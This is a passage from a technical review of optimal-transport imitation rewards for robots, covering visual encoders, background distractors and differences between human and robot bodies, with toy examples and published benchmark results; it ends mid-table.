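If every embedding lies within 5 degrees of a common direction, no two are more than 10 degrees apart, so their cosine distance is at most 0.015. The earlier three-frame example had distances up to 0.9, and dividing them all by 60 brings them into this range. With ε = 0.04, the original distances gave a plan almost identical to the exact one. With the smaller distances, the same ε gives entries between 0.094 and 0.133, close to the 0.111 of a uniform plan.

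But crowding alone does not destroy information. Shrinking ε by the same factor of 60 restores the transport plan. Rescaling the rewards, which Hu and colleagues' settings do automatically, makes up for their smaller size. A narrow cone causes lasting harm only if the small remaining differences mostly reflect something other than the task.

MAE's distances also seem to be poorly ordered, so a narrow cone can explain at most part of its failure. The evidence comes from nearest-neighbour classification, which assigns an image to a category by a vote among the most similar labelled images. Like the transport reward, this test uses distances between embeddings directly, without training a layer on top. MAE classified only 27.4 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Shrinking all distances by the same factor would not lower this score, because the same images would still be nearest.

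### Predicting reward quality from ImageNet

Among the encoders trained on ImageNet, nearest-neighbour accuracy correlated strongly with success under the transport reward (0.91). If this held generally, anyone could choose an encoder by looking up its accuracy instead of training robots.

The correlation covers only ten encoders because it excludes R3M, VIP, VFS and CLIP, which were trained on other data. With ten points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.91 runs from about 0.66 to 0.98. MAE also strongly affects the correlation because it is very low on both measures. If nine points are uncorrelated and a tenth lies five standard deviations below their average on both measures, the correlation across all ten is 0.71. The tenth point would have to lie ten standard deviations below to bring the correlation to 0.91, so the relationship probably holds to some extent among the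 other nine encoders. Hu and colleagues did not report the correlation without MAE.

A robot reward also depends on where objects are, which ImageNet accuracy does not measure. An encoder can score well on ImageNet by giving all photographs of hammers similar vectors, but a reward for picking up a hammer needs different vectors for the hammer on the table and the same hammer in the gripper. An encoder that recorded only which objects are present could classify every image correctly and still give every frame of a rollout the same reward. Two-view training could encourage this, because cropping an image changes where the objects appear in it. The strong results of two-view encoders suggest that they keep enough information about position for these tasks, but encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy won't necessarily keep more of it.

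The simulated scenes were also favourable. Object positions varied between episodes in Meta-World and Robosuite, but Hu and colleagues describe no changes in background or lighting. The correlation is therefore no evidence of which encoder would work best in a cluttered kitchen. It is good evidence against using MAE's embeddings directly in a cosine distance, but weaker evidence for choosing between two encoders that both classify well.

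### Encoders on a real robot

Haldar and colleagues compared encoders on real robots with FISH, which learns corrections to a simple base policy. Their own encoder learned from the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, and the others came from large outside collections. MVP is a masked autoencoder like MAE, but its training images came from the internet and from cameras worn by people. The table shows success rates over ten attempts:

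| Encoder | Flipping a bagel | Picking up a dollar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the demonstrations | 90% | 80% |
| MVP | 30% | 0% |
| R3M | 0% | 10% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0% | 0% |

The masked autoencoder did better than the other outside encoders on the bagel task, contrary to Hu and colleagues' ranking. But it succeeded in only three of ten trials. If its true success rate were the same as that of an encoder with no successes, a gap this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The result does not overturn the simulated comparison, but it is a reason not to reject every masked autoencoder based on one model.

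The gaps between encoders in the table are also not due to the reward alone. For the outside encoders, the base policy looked up similar demonstration images using the same embeddings as the reward, so a poor encoder also made the base policy worse. On the bagel task, the base policy alone succeeded in three of ten attempts with the demonstration encoder and in none with the ImageNet encoder. The dollar bill comparison is even less fair, because the demonstration encoder's 80 per cent appears to come from replaying the expert's actions, and image lookup failed with that encoder too.

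Haldar and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet encoder on the demonstrations with BYOL, a two-view method, and it failed on both tasks. Two-view training may need more variety than one to three short videos contain. Behaviour cloning uses the same few videos but also the recorded actions, so it favours features that help predict what the arm should do, such as the bagel's position. This advantage is lost when the demonstration is a video without actions.

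### Tests with newer encoders

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison of 14 encoders with newer ones such as DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP or V-JEPA 2. The closest is a smaller test by Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *ReGIL*, a method that learns from one demonstration. At every step, its reward uses a form of time warping to compare the robot's last five frames with the best-matching stretch of the demonstration. The encoder is frozen, and Zhang and colleagues tried three on Meta-World and LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks:

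| Encoder | Meta-World | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 53% | 47% |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| R3M | 45% | 17% |

The differences between encoders are small on Meta-World and large on LIBERO. Besides computing the reward, the encoder helps the robot choose actions early in training, when the robot finds the part of the demonstration that best matches its current situation and copies the expert's actions from there. Successful attempts then become examples for cloning. A poor encoder leaves the robot with fewer successes to learn from, which may explain much of the gap on the longer LIBERO tasks.

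Zhang and colleagues also tested TemporalOT's reward in place of their own, keeping the same exploration method and, according to the paper, the same frozen DINOv3 encoder. The transport reward did about as well as theirs on LIBERO but worse on Meta-World. Both clearly beat a reward based on similarity to a single demonstration frame. DINOv3 embeddings can therefore support a transport reward, at least when the robot also has successful attempts to copy. On a real arm, the method struggled when different plug positions looked alike, and lighting changes also affected it.

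Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, are more pessimistic about DINOv3. Their robot follows a video that a generative model makes for each attempt. They compared frames from one of these videos with real frames of the same drawer-opening movement. The DINOv3 similarities changed little when the scene changed slightly. A small encoder trained on the task's own three to five expert videos separated the stages of the movement more clearly. It was trained to give similar vectors to two shifted copies of one frame and different vectors to different frames, so it learned to distinguish moments within one task. Two-view training on ImageNet, by contrast, mostly teaches an encoder to distinguish unrelated photographs.

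This evidence is from heatmaps, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on DINOv3 rewards. They also found pretrained encoders sensitive to the blur and distortions in the generated frames. Their reward depends on whether a similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, so it needs clearly separated values, whereas a transport plan can work with a narrow range of distances if ε is small enough. ReGIL's results are better evidence about DINOv3 in a matching reward because they include trained policies, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare DINOv3 with an encoder trained on the task's own videos.

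General-purpose encoders failed more clearly on the simulated humanoid that Huey and colleagues used to test ORCA. As the humanoid raised its left arm, the cosine similarity to a goal image was noisy with both SigLIP and DINOv2. They report that training with off-the-shelf encoders failed whichever matching rule they used, but give no success rates for individual encoders. The joint-position network they used instead, a ResNet-50 retrained on 9,038 images, gave a smoother reward.

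The replacement gave a high reward when the humanoid fell, because the images no longer resembled the training data and the network predicted an upright body. Huey and colleagues added a second network to detect unfamiliar images and reduce the reward for them. Joint positions also contain no information about objects, so rewards based on them suit raising an arm better than moving a cup.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) provides more indirect evidence. It trains an encoder on video, then plans a robot's movements towards a goal image using a version that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. In a reaching task, the planning cost changed fairly smoothly as the arm moved and curved towards a minimum, which makes good actions easier to find and would also help a reward. But the test concerned the arm's position, which even a poor reward often captures, and the method uses the cost to choose actions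 rather than to match two videos.

Another approach trains the comparison instead of using a fixed distance. *RARM* (2026) adds small trainable layers to DINOv3 and passes a rollout clip and a reference clip to a network that scores how well they correspond. Like a policy, this network can learn to give more weight to a small change in the block than to a large change in the arm. The quality of the reward then depends on the comparison's training examples as well as the encoder.

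## How backgrounds and distractors distort the reward

Most of the encoder tests described so far used the same scene for the demonstration and the rollout. In real use, someone may change the tablecloth or leave a mug on the table between the two recordings. The encoder represents these changes in the same vector as the objects that matter to the task, so the distance between vectors reflects both.

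### A toy embedding with a background

An invented embedding shows how much this can matter. One part of the vector, s, has length 1 and describes the task, for example the position of a block. The other part describes the background and has length β, so the whole vector is (s, βb), where b also has length 1. Real encoders do not separate the two so neatly. If two frames have task distance d = 1 − s · s′ and background distance e = 1 − b · b′, the cosine distance between the whole vectors is

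(d + β²e) / (1 + β²).

This is a weighted average of the two distances. With β = 3, the background has nine tenths of the weight.

| Task distance | No background | Same background in both videos | Backgrounds at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If both videos share the background, every distance is divided by 1 + β². With β = 3, a task distance of 0.5 becomes 0.05, and at ε = 0.05 its Sinkhorn weight exp(−C/ε) rises from 0.00005 to 0.37. A perfect match still has a weight of 1, so the transport plan becomes more uniform.

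If the robot's background is at right angles to the expert's, the same two cases have distances of 0.90 and 0.95. The different background adds 0.9 to every cost, and therefore to the total cost of every plan, so the optimal plan is the same as with a shared background. But most of each reward now comes from the difference in background.

Setting ε to a tenth of the median cost works for a shared background, since ε shrinks along with the costs, but it fails when the backgrounds differ. In the three-frame example, the median cost rises to 0.94, so ε is 0.094, which is larger than the whole range of the costs. The good attempt then scores −0.932 in total and the robot that freezes in its second pose scores −0.930, so freezing gets the higher reward. Subtracting the smallest cost from the whole table before computing the median avoids this.

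Distances between raw images can also be nearly equal. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots the pixel distance to a goal image as a simulated point moves to the goal. The distance stayed at the same noisy level until the point was near the goal. It never fell to zero, even at the exact goal position, because no two images matched perfectly.

### Changing the rewards without changing the plan

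With squared straight-line distances, the effect of the background on the plan can be separated from its effect on the rewards. Suppose the background adds one term that depends only on the robot frame and another that depends only on the expert frame:

C_tj = D_tj + a_t + b_j,

where D_tj is the task cost. Every transport plan has the same row and column sums, so the two extra terms add the same amount to the cost of every plan. The best plan therefore stays the same, with or without smoothing. The rewards do not:

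r_t = −Σ_j D_tj μ_tj − a_t/T − Σ_j b_j μ_tj.

For example, a lamp with a motion sensor might turn on when the arm reaches the goal in the good attempt, adding 0.3 to the cost of matching the third robot frame to each demonstration frame. The third frame is still matched to the same demonstration frame, but its reward falls from −0.033 to −0.133, which is now the lowest of the three even though the arm has reached the goal.

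The background can change the matching only if it varies in both videos. If it stays constant in either one, its contribution to the cost splits into two terms, each of which depends on the frame from only one video. With cosine distances the separation is less clean, because a changing background also changes the length of the embedding vector.

This protection comes from the fixed row and column sums, so rules without them lack it. ORCA, which multiplies the robot's closeness to every expert frame in turn, is affected most. With λ = 1, an extra distance of 0.9 multiplies the coverage by 0.41 for each expert frame, leaving about 0.0001 of it after ten frames.

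### Four kinds of change

A fixed change of scene, such as a new tablecloth, lowers all rewards by about the same amount. The ranking of rollouts stays the same if they all have the same length, but it may change if the robot can end an episode early. With weights of 1/T, an added transport cost of 0.9 lowers the total by 0.9 whatever the episode's length. If a program multiplies the rewards by T to keep them from shrinking, every step's reward is −0.9 or lower. A perfect attempt of 100 steps then scores −90, while a robot that ends the episode after 20 steps by knocking the block off the table scores no lower than −22 in the toy embedding. The exponential curve used in Optimal Transport Reward labelling avoids this incentive to fail early because it keeps every reward positive.

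Distractors that move by themselves, such as a person walking behind the table, add noise to the reward, which the critic can average out given enough practice. If people also walk past in the demonstration, the plan may match frames by where the person is instead of by the stage of the task. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) trains simulated robots in front of natural videos. One in every three videos shows a recording of the same or a similar robot, which is a particularly hard distractor because an encoder that picks out robots will keep it too.

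A distractor that the robot can move is more dangerous because the robot can earn reward for the wrong behaviour. Suppose a misplaced mug adds 0.5 to every cost and the unmoved block adds 0.2. The robot then gains more reward by putting the mug where it stood in the demonstration than by moving the block. It may also gain reward by hiding the mug from the camera with its arm.

Other distractors move as the task progresses in the demonstration. For example, the shadow of the expert's arm moves across the table as the arm brings the block to the goal. The robot can cast the same shadow without carrying the block and collect part of the reward for each stage. More practice does not help, because it only makes the robot better at reproducing the shadow. The most common distractor of this kind is the arm itself.

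### Tests with changed scenes

*Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the closest test of a transport reward. They recorded experts in clean simulated scenes, then trained the learners with new backgrounds, white noise or randomly masked parts of the image. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged body stand. ROT was one of six existing methods in the comparison.

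In clean scenes, all the methods performed about equally well. With altered images, ROT and the other existing methods did clearly worse than the new method, RILIR. Changed backgrounds were much harder than noise or masking. RILIR came close to the expert with noise or masking, but made only partial progress with changed backgrounds. Training ROT with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, helped in some cases but not in others. The performance of an adversarial method that averages its reward over image patches dropped severely, perhaps because many patches show only background.

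These results come from three runs per method, and they do not isolate the reward, because the policies also received the altered images. ROT started from a policy cloned in the clean scene, which could fail against a new background even with a perfect reward. The earlier camera test in *See to Touch* isolates the reward better, because the policy practised from the new viewpoint and only the demonstration used the old one. Success still fell steeply in that test.

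Other researchers have measured how far a reward moves when only the image changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, changed the camera or the lighting in expert videos and left the robot's behaviour as it was. They compared four learned rewards, none of which uses optimal transport. VIPER scores how probable a video-prediction model finds the frames, Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a video generator, and ReWiND estimates progress from the video and a written instruction. Their own method, DiTaR, scores how well the observed changes fit a learned model of the task. The table shows the average change in reward on Meta-World:

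| Change to the video | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shifted | 24.3% | 44.6% | 42.8% | 59.5% |
| Camera turned by 8° | 28.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% | 55.0% |
| Strong lighting change | 19.4% | 49.7% | 39.3% | 30.1% |

On real videos, DiTaR's reward changed by 1.6 to 4.3 per cent, and the rewards of the other three methods changed by 10 to 61 per cent. These figures measure only the size of the change, and a small change that reverses the order of good and bad frames may harm policy training more than a larger drop that is even across all frames. Part of DiTaR's stability may come from its training data, since it learned from large collections of real robot videos with varied viewpoints, while the other three learned only from expert videos of the test tasks.

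Vision-language rewards, which compare an image with a description of the task, have the same weakness. When *MARVL* (2026) switched the camera every five steps during a correct movement, the unmodified reward fluctuated drastically. Using several cameras at once can help. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted a learned progress estimator to combine views, which reduced its error by 41 to 69 per cent compared with averaging separate estimates for each view.

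### Removing the background from the image

The simplest fix is to choose an encoder with a small β, which requires no human judgement about features, unlike the preference-based method that Tian and colleagues tried in a cluttered scene. *GIRL* (2026) argues that DINOv2's summary vector for an image changes little with the background but strongly with the posture of the body in the foreground. However, it uses the encoder to stabilize a model that predicts future states, not to compute a matching reward.

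A vector that ignores the background can still record positions inaccurately. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) compared DINO distances with pixel distances on two simulated tasks with randomly changed backgrounds. The robot needed fewer new plans before succeeding with DINO when it opened a box, but fewer with pixels when it slid a brick. The paper attributes this to DINO discarding fine spatial detail, which matters when the brick has to stop in the right place.

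The same paper proposes masking the background with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, so that the encoder receives only the relevant regions. Cropping is a cruder way to do this. Both methods make the backgrounds of the two videos alike, but they don't remove the background part of the embedding, since a large black area may also add a component that the embeddings share. That component is harmless once ε is set to suit the smaller distances.

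A mask can also remove something the task depends on. In the two-object task, a mask that keeps only the objects deletes the goal region marked on the table, so if someone moves the goal, the reward still favours the old position.

Learned reward models can fail to credit a success when the decisive event is out of view. In one example from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Most of the models did not give the wrist video the credit they gave the front video of the same success. A crop around the gripper could hide the outcome in the same way.

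### Features that predict the robot's actions

RILIR changes what the encoder learns by having a second network use the embeddings of two consecutive frames to predict the action the robot took between them. A background unrelated to the action does not help this prediction, so the training favours features of the moving body. RILIR also adds a discriminator's score to the transport reward.

In Li and colleagues' tests on two Meta-World tasks with masked images, removing the action prediction lowered final performance, while removing the discriminator mainly slowed learning. The features therefore seem to matter more than the discriminator for final performance, although these tests did not include changed backgrounds. The method needs the expert's recorded actions, so it can't learn from an ordinary human video. Li and colleagues also warn that it may fail if the scenes differ greatly or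 if the same action has different effects in each.

An encoder trained to predict actions can omit the object that matters for the task. An arm's movement may reveal the action completely, whether or not a block is on the table. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) demonstrates this with a game in which the player catches fruit. Features trained to predict the action did not record the fruit's position accurately, and policies using them failed. Random coloured circles in the background made the results even worse. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) reports a similar problem in a maze with a photographic background. Features trained on single steps captured the moving point but mostly missed the obstacles, which affect movement only at close range. The paper proposes learning features that also reflect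 the effects of later actions.

### Following the object

Another approach compares how the objects move and leaves appearance out of the reward. Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, trained a real four-fingered hand this way from one human video per task. A segmentation model finds the object in the first frame from a short text prompt such as "orange bread", and a tracking model follows points on it through the video. The reward at time t is the negative distance between the object's average displacement in the robot's video and that in the human's.

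After at most an hour of practice, the hand picked up bread in eight of ten trials, slid and picked up a card in seven, and opened a music box in six. Guzey and colleagues also tried ordinary transport rewards on ResNet-18 embeddings. These did about as well for sliding a sheet of paper, where the object fills much of the image. They failed on the music box, where the camera was close and the difference between the human and robot hands dominated the image.

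Applying transport to the coordinates of the tracked points did not solve the problem, because the points in one video do not correspond to those in the other. Suppose the tracker follows two points, 10 centimetres apart, on an object that is in the same position in both videos. If it lists them in opposite order, each entry in the list differs by 10 centimetres between the videos. The average displacement of the points doesn't depend on their order.

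The average position may change very little when a lid swings open, so Guzey and colleagues added a measure of rotation for the music box. The reward also compares the videos at equal times, so it loses optimal transport's tolerance for differences in pace. A hand that covers the object can also disrupt the tracking.

Rewards based only on objects give no guidance until the robot touches one, because the object stays still whether the robot misses by a centimetre or a metre. Guzey and colleagues avoid this problem by first replaying the human's fingertip path on the robot. *VIEW* (2024) also starts from the human hand's trajectory, and rewards the robot for moving an object along the same path as in a human video. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* predicts how points on the relevant objects should move next and rewards the robot when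 they move in that direction, instead of comparing their positions.

### Transport between object masks

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport to move mass between places in an image, whereas the rewards above move weight between the frames of two videos. Its encoder divides a scene into 16 components called slots, without labels, and gives each slot a mask showing where it appears. The system uses transport for planning rather than as an imitation reward. To choose an action, it predicts the masks that would result from many possible actions and compares them with the masks of a goal image. It calculates the cost of moving each predicted mask to its goal position from squared distances across the image.

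The transport cost shrinks as a red block approaches its target, even when the two do not overlap. On 108 simulated robot-arm cases, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 86.1 per cent. A version with the same type of predictor but ordinary image features and point-by-point distances succeeded in 58.3 per cent, even though it received the true target position until the arm was within 30 centimetres.

Both the masks and the transport contribute to that gap. When Wen and colleagues kept the masks but removed transport from planning, success fell from 92 to 82 per cent on pushing a T-shaped object and from 90 to 78 per cent on moving between rooms with new layouts. Each figure comes from 50 cases. On the robot arm, they tested this change only for reaching, where success fell from 18 of 18 cases to 16 of 18.

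Transport here is unbalanced, because a mask changes size when something blocks the view. Ignoring the smoothing, moving one unit of mass over a squared distance c costs

2ρ (1 − exp(−c/2ρ)),

where ρ is the penalty for changing the amount of mass. The cost can never exceed 2ρ, so if ρ is too small, the reward for approaching a distant target nearly disappears again.

To stop the background from dominating, Slot-JEPA gives more weight to slots that differ between the starting image and the goal. A slot that stays the same can receive as little as one hundredth of the largest weight. This works for a wall, but a full glass that should stay upright also looks the same in both images, so knocking it over may barely lower the reward. Two objects may also be merged into one slot, or one object split across several, and a merged slot doesn't show which of its objects has moved.

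### Leaving out the disturbed frames

Partial and unbalanced transport between video frames can help if a disturbance is brief. Zhu and colleagues suggest them for demonstrations that contain outliers or cover only part of a task. If a person walks through 10 of 100 expert frames, partial transport can match only the other 90. But it may instead drop the frames that show success, as in the earlier example of an unfinished attempt.

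Neither variant removes a background that differs in every frame, and unbalanced transport can make this case worse. With both penalties set to 0.5, two frames that match at cost c keep a share exp(−c) of their weight. A perfect task match with an orthogonal background has a cost of 0.90 and keeps 0.41 of its weight, while the poor match keeps 0.39. In both cases the background leaves more than half the weight unmatched, almost regardless of what the robot did. Ordinary transport would keep the same plan in the new scene.

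## When the expert and the robot have different bodies

An arm is a harder distractor than a tablecloth because it fills much of the image and moves in step with the task. The robot also controls its arm directly, but can move an object only after touching it. Early practice can therefore improve the match between the robot's arm and the expert's long before the object moves.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, the position o of the object and the position a of the arm, and matching two frames costs

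(o − o′)² + w (a − a′)²,

where w sets how much the arm counts. The expert moves the object from 0 to 2 in three frames, and its arm moves with the object. A robot that stays at 0 throughout has a transport cost of 5(1 + w)/3. If it copies the path of the arm without touching the object, the cost falls to 5/3. With w = 4, this empty gesture already earns four fifths of the possible improvement.

The problem described so far can occur even when the two bodies are identical. Huey and colleagues suspected this kind of problem when ORCA's robots followed the arm's movement but missed the object. A different body adds a conflict between matching the expert's arm positions and doing the job, because the robot's arm may have to be somewhere else. If the robot's gripper is 3 units longer than the expert's hand, for example, copying the expert's arm positions makes the gripper overshoot and miss the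 object. To hold the object, the robot's arm has to stay 3 units back from where the expert's arm was.

| Video | Object | Arm | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | |
| Rollout A, misses the object | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 5/3 |
| Rollout B, moves the object | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 9w |

In both rollouts, matching the frames in order gives the lowest cost. Rollout A, the failed one, earns more reward whenever 9w is greater than 5/3, so whenever w is above 5/27 (about 0.19). If the arm counts as much as the object (w = 1), the successful rollout has a cost of 9 and the failed one has a cost of 1.67, so a robot that found the right movement by chance would learn to abandon it.

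Differences in colour or texture alone do less damage. If showing metal instead of skin adds a similar amount to every rollout's transport cost, the ranking of the rollouts stays the same. Editing the video to make the expert's hand look like a gripper therefore solves only part of the problem.

Because the arm moves in both videos, it can also change which frames match, which a fixed background cannot do under squared distances. Suppose the robot works from the opposite side, so its arm goes through 5, 4, 3 while the object correctly goes through 0, 1, 2. For w above 1, the optimal plan matches the frames in reverse order, pairing the robot's last frame, where the object has arrived, with the expert's first frame, where the object has not yet moved.

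Some physical differences make it impossible for a robot to copy the expert's movements. The survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that a human hand can move in more ways than most robot grippers, so several human movements may correspond to the same robot command, and others to none. It suggests supervising the robot by the intended interaction and by what happens to the object.

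### Rewarding the movement of the object

In the toy example, this means setting w to zero. HuDOR, the object-tracking reward of Guzey and colleagues, does this and compares the two videos without a transport plan.

HuDOR lets the robot hand learn its own way of moving the object, and the trained hand moved differently from the human one. This freedom was necessary because replaying the human's fingertip path on the robot mostly failed, even with the object in the same place. The two hands had different shapes, and the recorded hand positions contained errors.

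A policy cloned from 30 human demonstrations, with object positions among its inputs, picked up bread in three of ten trials and never succeeded with the card or the music box. HuDOR, which practised on the robot with one demonstration, succeeded in most trials on all three tasks. The comparison shows that correcting the human's movements on the robot helps, but it does not separate the effect of the reward from that of practice.

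The human's body still matters at the start of training because the robot begins from the recorded fingertip path. A virtual-reality headset measures that path, and the person has to perform the task in the robot's scene, so HuDOR cannot learn from an ordinary internet video.

Another approach keeps a reward for the body but limits its influence. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) combines a reward for following the object's path with one for following the hand's. It first converts the human hand motion into joint positions for the robot hand, so that both sides of the comparison describe the same body. Part of the hand reward is

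1 − tanh(α ‖q − q̂‖),

where q is the robot's joint positions, q̂ is the converted human ones and α sets the scale. This term always lies between 0 and 1, so even a large mismatch costs a limited amount. In the toy example, charging w · tanh(3) per frame for the arm instead of 9w would raise the threshold at which the failed rollout wins from 0.19 to about 1.7. The conversion is imperfect, however, and the method needed carefully tuned weights.

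*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* uses a motion-prediction reward that needs no reference path for the hand or the object. An hour of practice with this reward on a real robot raised a cloned policy's success rate by over 30 per cent. Training the encoder on human preferences is another way to make w small. Tian and colleagues tested this by switching from a Franka arm to a Kuka arm, and on X-MAGICAL, a benchmark with simulated agents of different shapes.

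### Comparing distances within each video

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance, mentioned earlier for videos without a common embedding space, never compares a robot frame with an expert frame, so the two videos' embedding vectors can have different numbers of dimensions.

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, turned this distance into a reward. With x for the robot's frames, y for the expert's, and the usual constraints on the transport plan μ, the squared distance is

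GW² = min over μ of Σ_t Σ_t′ Σ_j Σ_j′ |d_R(x_t, x_t′) − d_E(y_j, y_j′)|² μ_tj μ_t′j′.

Here d_R measures distance within the robot's video and d_E within the expert's. If the plan matches robot frame t to expert frame j, and t′ to j′, then the two robot frames should be as far apart as the two expert frames. The reward for frame t is minus its share of the sum:

r_t = −Σ_t′ Σ_j Σ_j′ |d_R(x_t, x_t′) − d_E(y_j, y_j′)|² μ_tj μ_t′j′.

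In the toy example, we can measure the straight-line distance between two frames of the same video as √((o − o′)² + w(a − a′)²). The longer gripper shifts every arm position by 3, which doesn't change these distances, so the successful rollout gets a perfect score for any w. In the failed rollout, consecutive frames are √w apart instead of √(1 + w), and the squared distance GW² is 0.23 for w = 1, so the robot that moves the object now gets the higher reward.

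But the arm can still outweigh the object. With w = 100, the failed rollout's GW² drops to 0.003, so moving the object adds almost nothing to the reward. The ranking can also go wrong again if the robot's arm has to travel a different distance. Suppose it must go through 3, 5, 7 to move the object correctly. With w = 1, GW² is 0.90 for this success and 0.23 for the failure.

The distances within a video also stay the same if the movement is rotated or mirrored. If the expert pushes a block to the right, a robot that pushes it to the left can get a perfect score. A robot that performs the task backwards, taking a cup out of a cupboard instead of putting it in, can also get a perfect score because the formula ignores the order of the frames.

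Fickinger and colleagues show that the method works if a distance-preserving map links the expert's states and actions to the robot's and also preserves the rewards, starting positions and effects of actions. Minimising the Gromov–Wasserstein distance then gives a policy that is an isometric copy of an optimal one, meaning that all distances between its states and actions are the same. The theorem does not guarantee that the copy is itself optimal.

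The experiments, each with one demonstration, show the strength and the limit of this result. In a maze that mirrored the expert's, the agent learned to reach the goal. The shape of the maze rules out isometric copies that fail. Another agent learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart from a demonstration by a simple pendulum, although the cart's state-action vectors had five numbers and the pendulum's had three. A two-legged walker learned to move from a demonstration by a running simulated cheetah, but the random seed determined whether it went forwards or backwards, so someone who wants it to go forwards has to look at the results and choose.

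A simple success signal might help with that choice. When Fickinger and colleagues added a reward for reaching the end of the maze, the agent did about as well as one that used ordinary transport and a demonstration by its own kind of body. They did not test whether such a signal makes the walker go forwards reliably.

If the two videos share an embedding space, subtracting each video's average embedding also removes a constant shift between them and preserves the direction of movement. In the toy example, the ordinary transport cost becomes 0 for the successful rollout and 2/3 for the failed one. The subtraction discards the object's absolute position, so moving it from 5 to 7 would score as well as moving it from 0 to 2.

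Fickinger and colleagues tested the Gromov–Wasserstein reward only on states and actions from simulators, not on image embeddings. Their results are evidence that the reward can work across bodies when the data describe the movement cleanly, but with image embeddings, a large arm could dominate the distances within each video.

### Finding human clips that match robot clips

*One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport to prepare training data. Its method, RHyME, trains a policy that takes a human video as input and performs the same series of tasks. Training such a policy directly would require pairs of human and robot videos, which are expensive to collect. RHyME instead starts with long robot recordings, which include actions, and a separate collection of short human clips.

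It first trains an encoder on both collections, grouping frames that look similar and giving nearby frames in a video similar vectors. It then freezes the encoder and cuts each robot video into short segments. For each segment, it computes the transport cost to every human clip, using cosine distances and the Sinkhorn algorithm, and selects the clip with the lowest cost. It joins the selected clips into an imagined human demonstration of what the robot did. The policy learns to predict the robot's recorded actions, sometimes from the robot video and sometimes from the imagined human one.

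Choosing a clip is easier than rewarding a robot because all the candidates show the same kind of body. In the toy example, the transport cost between the successful robot rollout and a human clip is 9w if the hand moves the object, and 9w + 5/3 if the hand makes the same movement without the object. The right clip therefore has the lower cost for every w ≥ 0. The policy also learns only from recorded actions, so it cannot exploit errors in the cost through practice.

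Kedia and colleagues tested three levels of mismatch in a simulated kitchen. In the easiest, a sphere replaced the image of the gripper but followed the same path. In the next, the demonstrator also handled objects differently, for example lifting something that the robot would drag. In the hardest, the demonstrator did two tasks at once, as a person with two hands might. They compared RHyME with XSkill, an earlier method that trains only on robot videos and relies on human embeddings being similar enough. RHyME's advantage was largest at the hardest level, where it scored 53 per cent and XSkill scored 1 per cent.

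Transport suits this case because it can split a frame's weight, so a frame that shows the demonstrator moving a kettle and turning on a light can match robot frames from both tasks. Kedia and colleagues also tried temporal cycle-consistency, which finds a frame's nearest neighbour in the other video and checks whether that neighbour leads back to the same place. This check could fail if a robot frame of the kettle led to the two-task frame, and that frame led back to a robot frame of the light. Transport did better on all three levels. It ignores order, which is a weakness in a reward but may have helped here because two simultaneous tasks have no order to preserve.

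On a real arm, with about 15 minutes of human clips and 40 robot recordings, RHyME completed 67 per cent of the tasks in combinations absent from training, compared with 33 per cent for XSkill. These results come from ten human videos. XSkill never attempted the light switch when following a human video, while RHyME completed that task nine times out of ten in the new combinations. RHyME still needs robot recordings of every task and of the transitions between them, so it cannot teach the robot a new skill from one human video.

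*BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) finds such pairs without transport. It trains an encoder with a form of cycle-consistency that allows several matches for one frame, then uses time warping to find the human segment that best fits each robot segment. The encoder processes several past frames at once, and its training gives less weight to frames without a counterpart in the other body's video. On two real tasks, in situations that appeared only in the human data, the full method improved performance by an average of 45 per cent over training on human and robot data without the method's additional steps. Removing the alignment reduced performance substantially.

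### Transport as a training loss

Optimal transport can also train the encoder. In co-training, a policy learns by cloning both human hand movements and robot actions. An added transport loss trains the network to encode human and robot data as similar internal vectors, called latents.

A transport reward keeps the encoder's distances fixed, at least for one scoring, so the robot lowers the transport cost by changing its behaviour. With the loss, the network instead changes its latents to lower the cost, since the recorded behaviour is fixed. It can do this without learning any correspondence, for example by shrinking every latent to a tenth of its size, which cuts the squared distances by 99 per cent.

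*EgoBridge* (Punamiya, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses movements as well as latents to guide the loss. For each robot sample in a batch, it uses time warping to find the human sample with the most similar movement. It then multiplies that pair's cost by a small number, so the transport plan tends to match the two. In the main ablation, a robot had to put a toy into a drawer and close it. The robot data covered three quarters of the drawers, and the human data covered all of them.

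| Training | Familiar drawers | Drawers seen only in human data |
|---|---|---|
| Transport guided by time warping | 47% | 33% |
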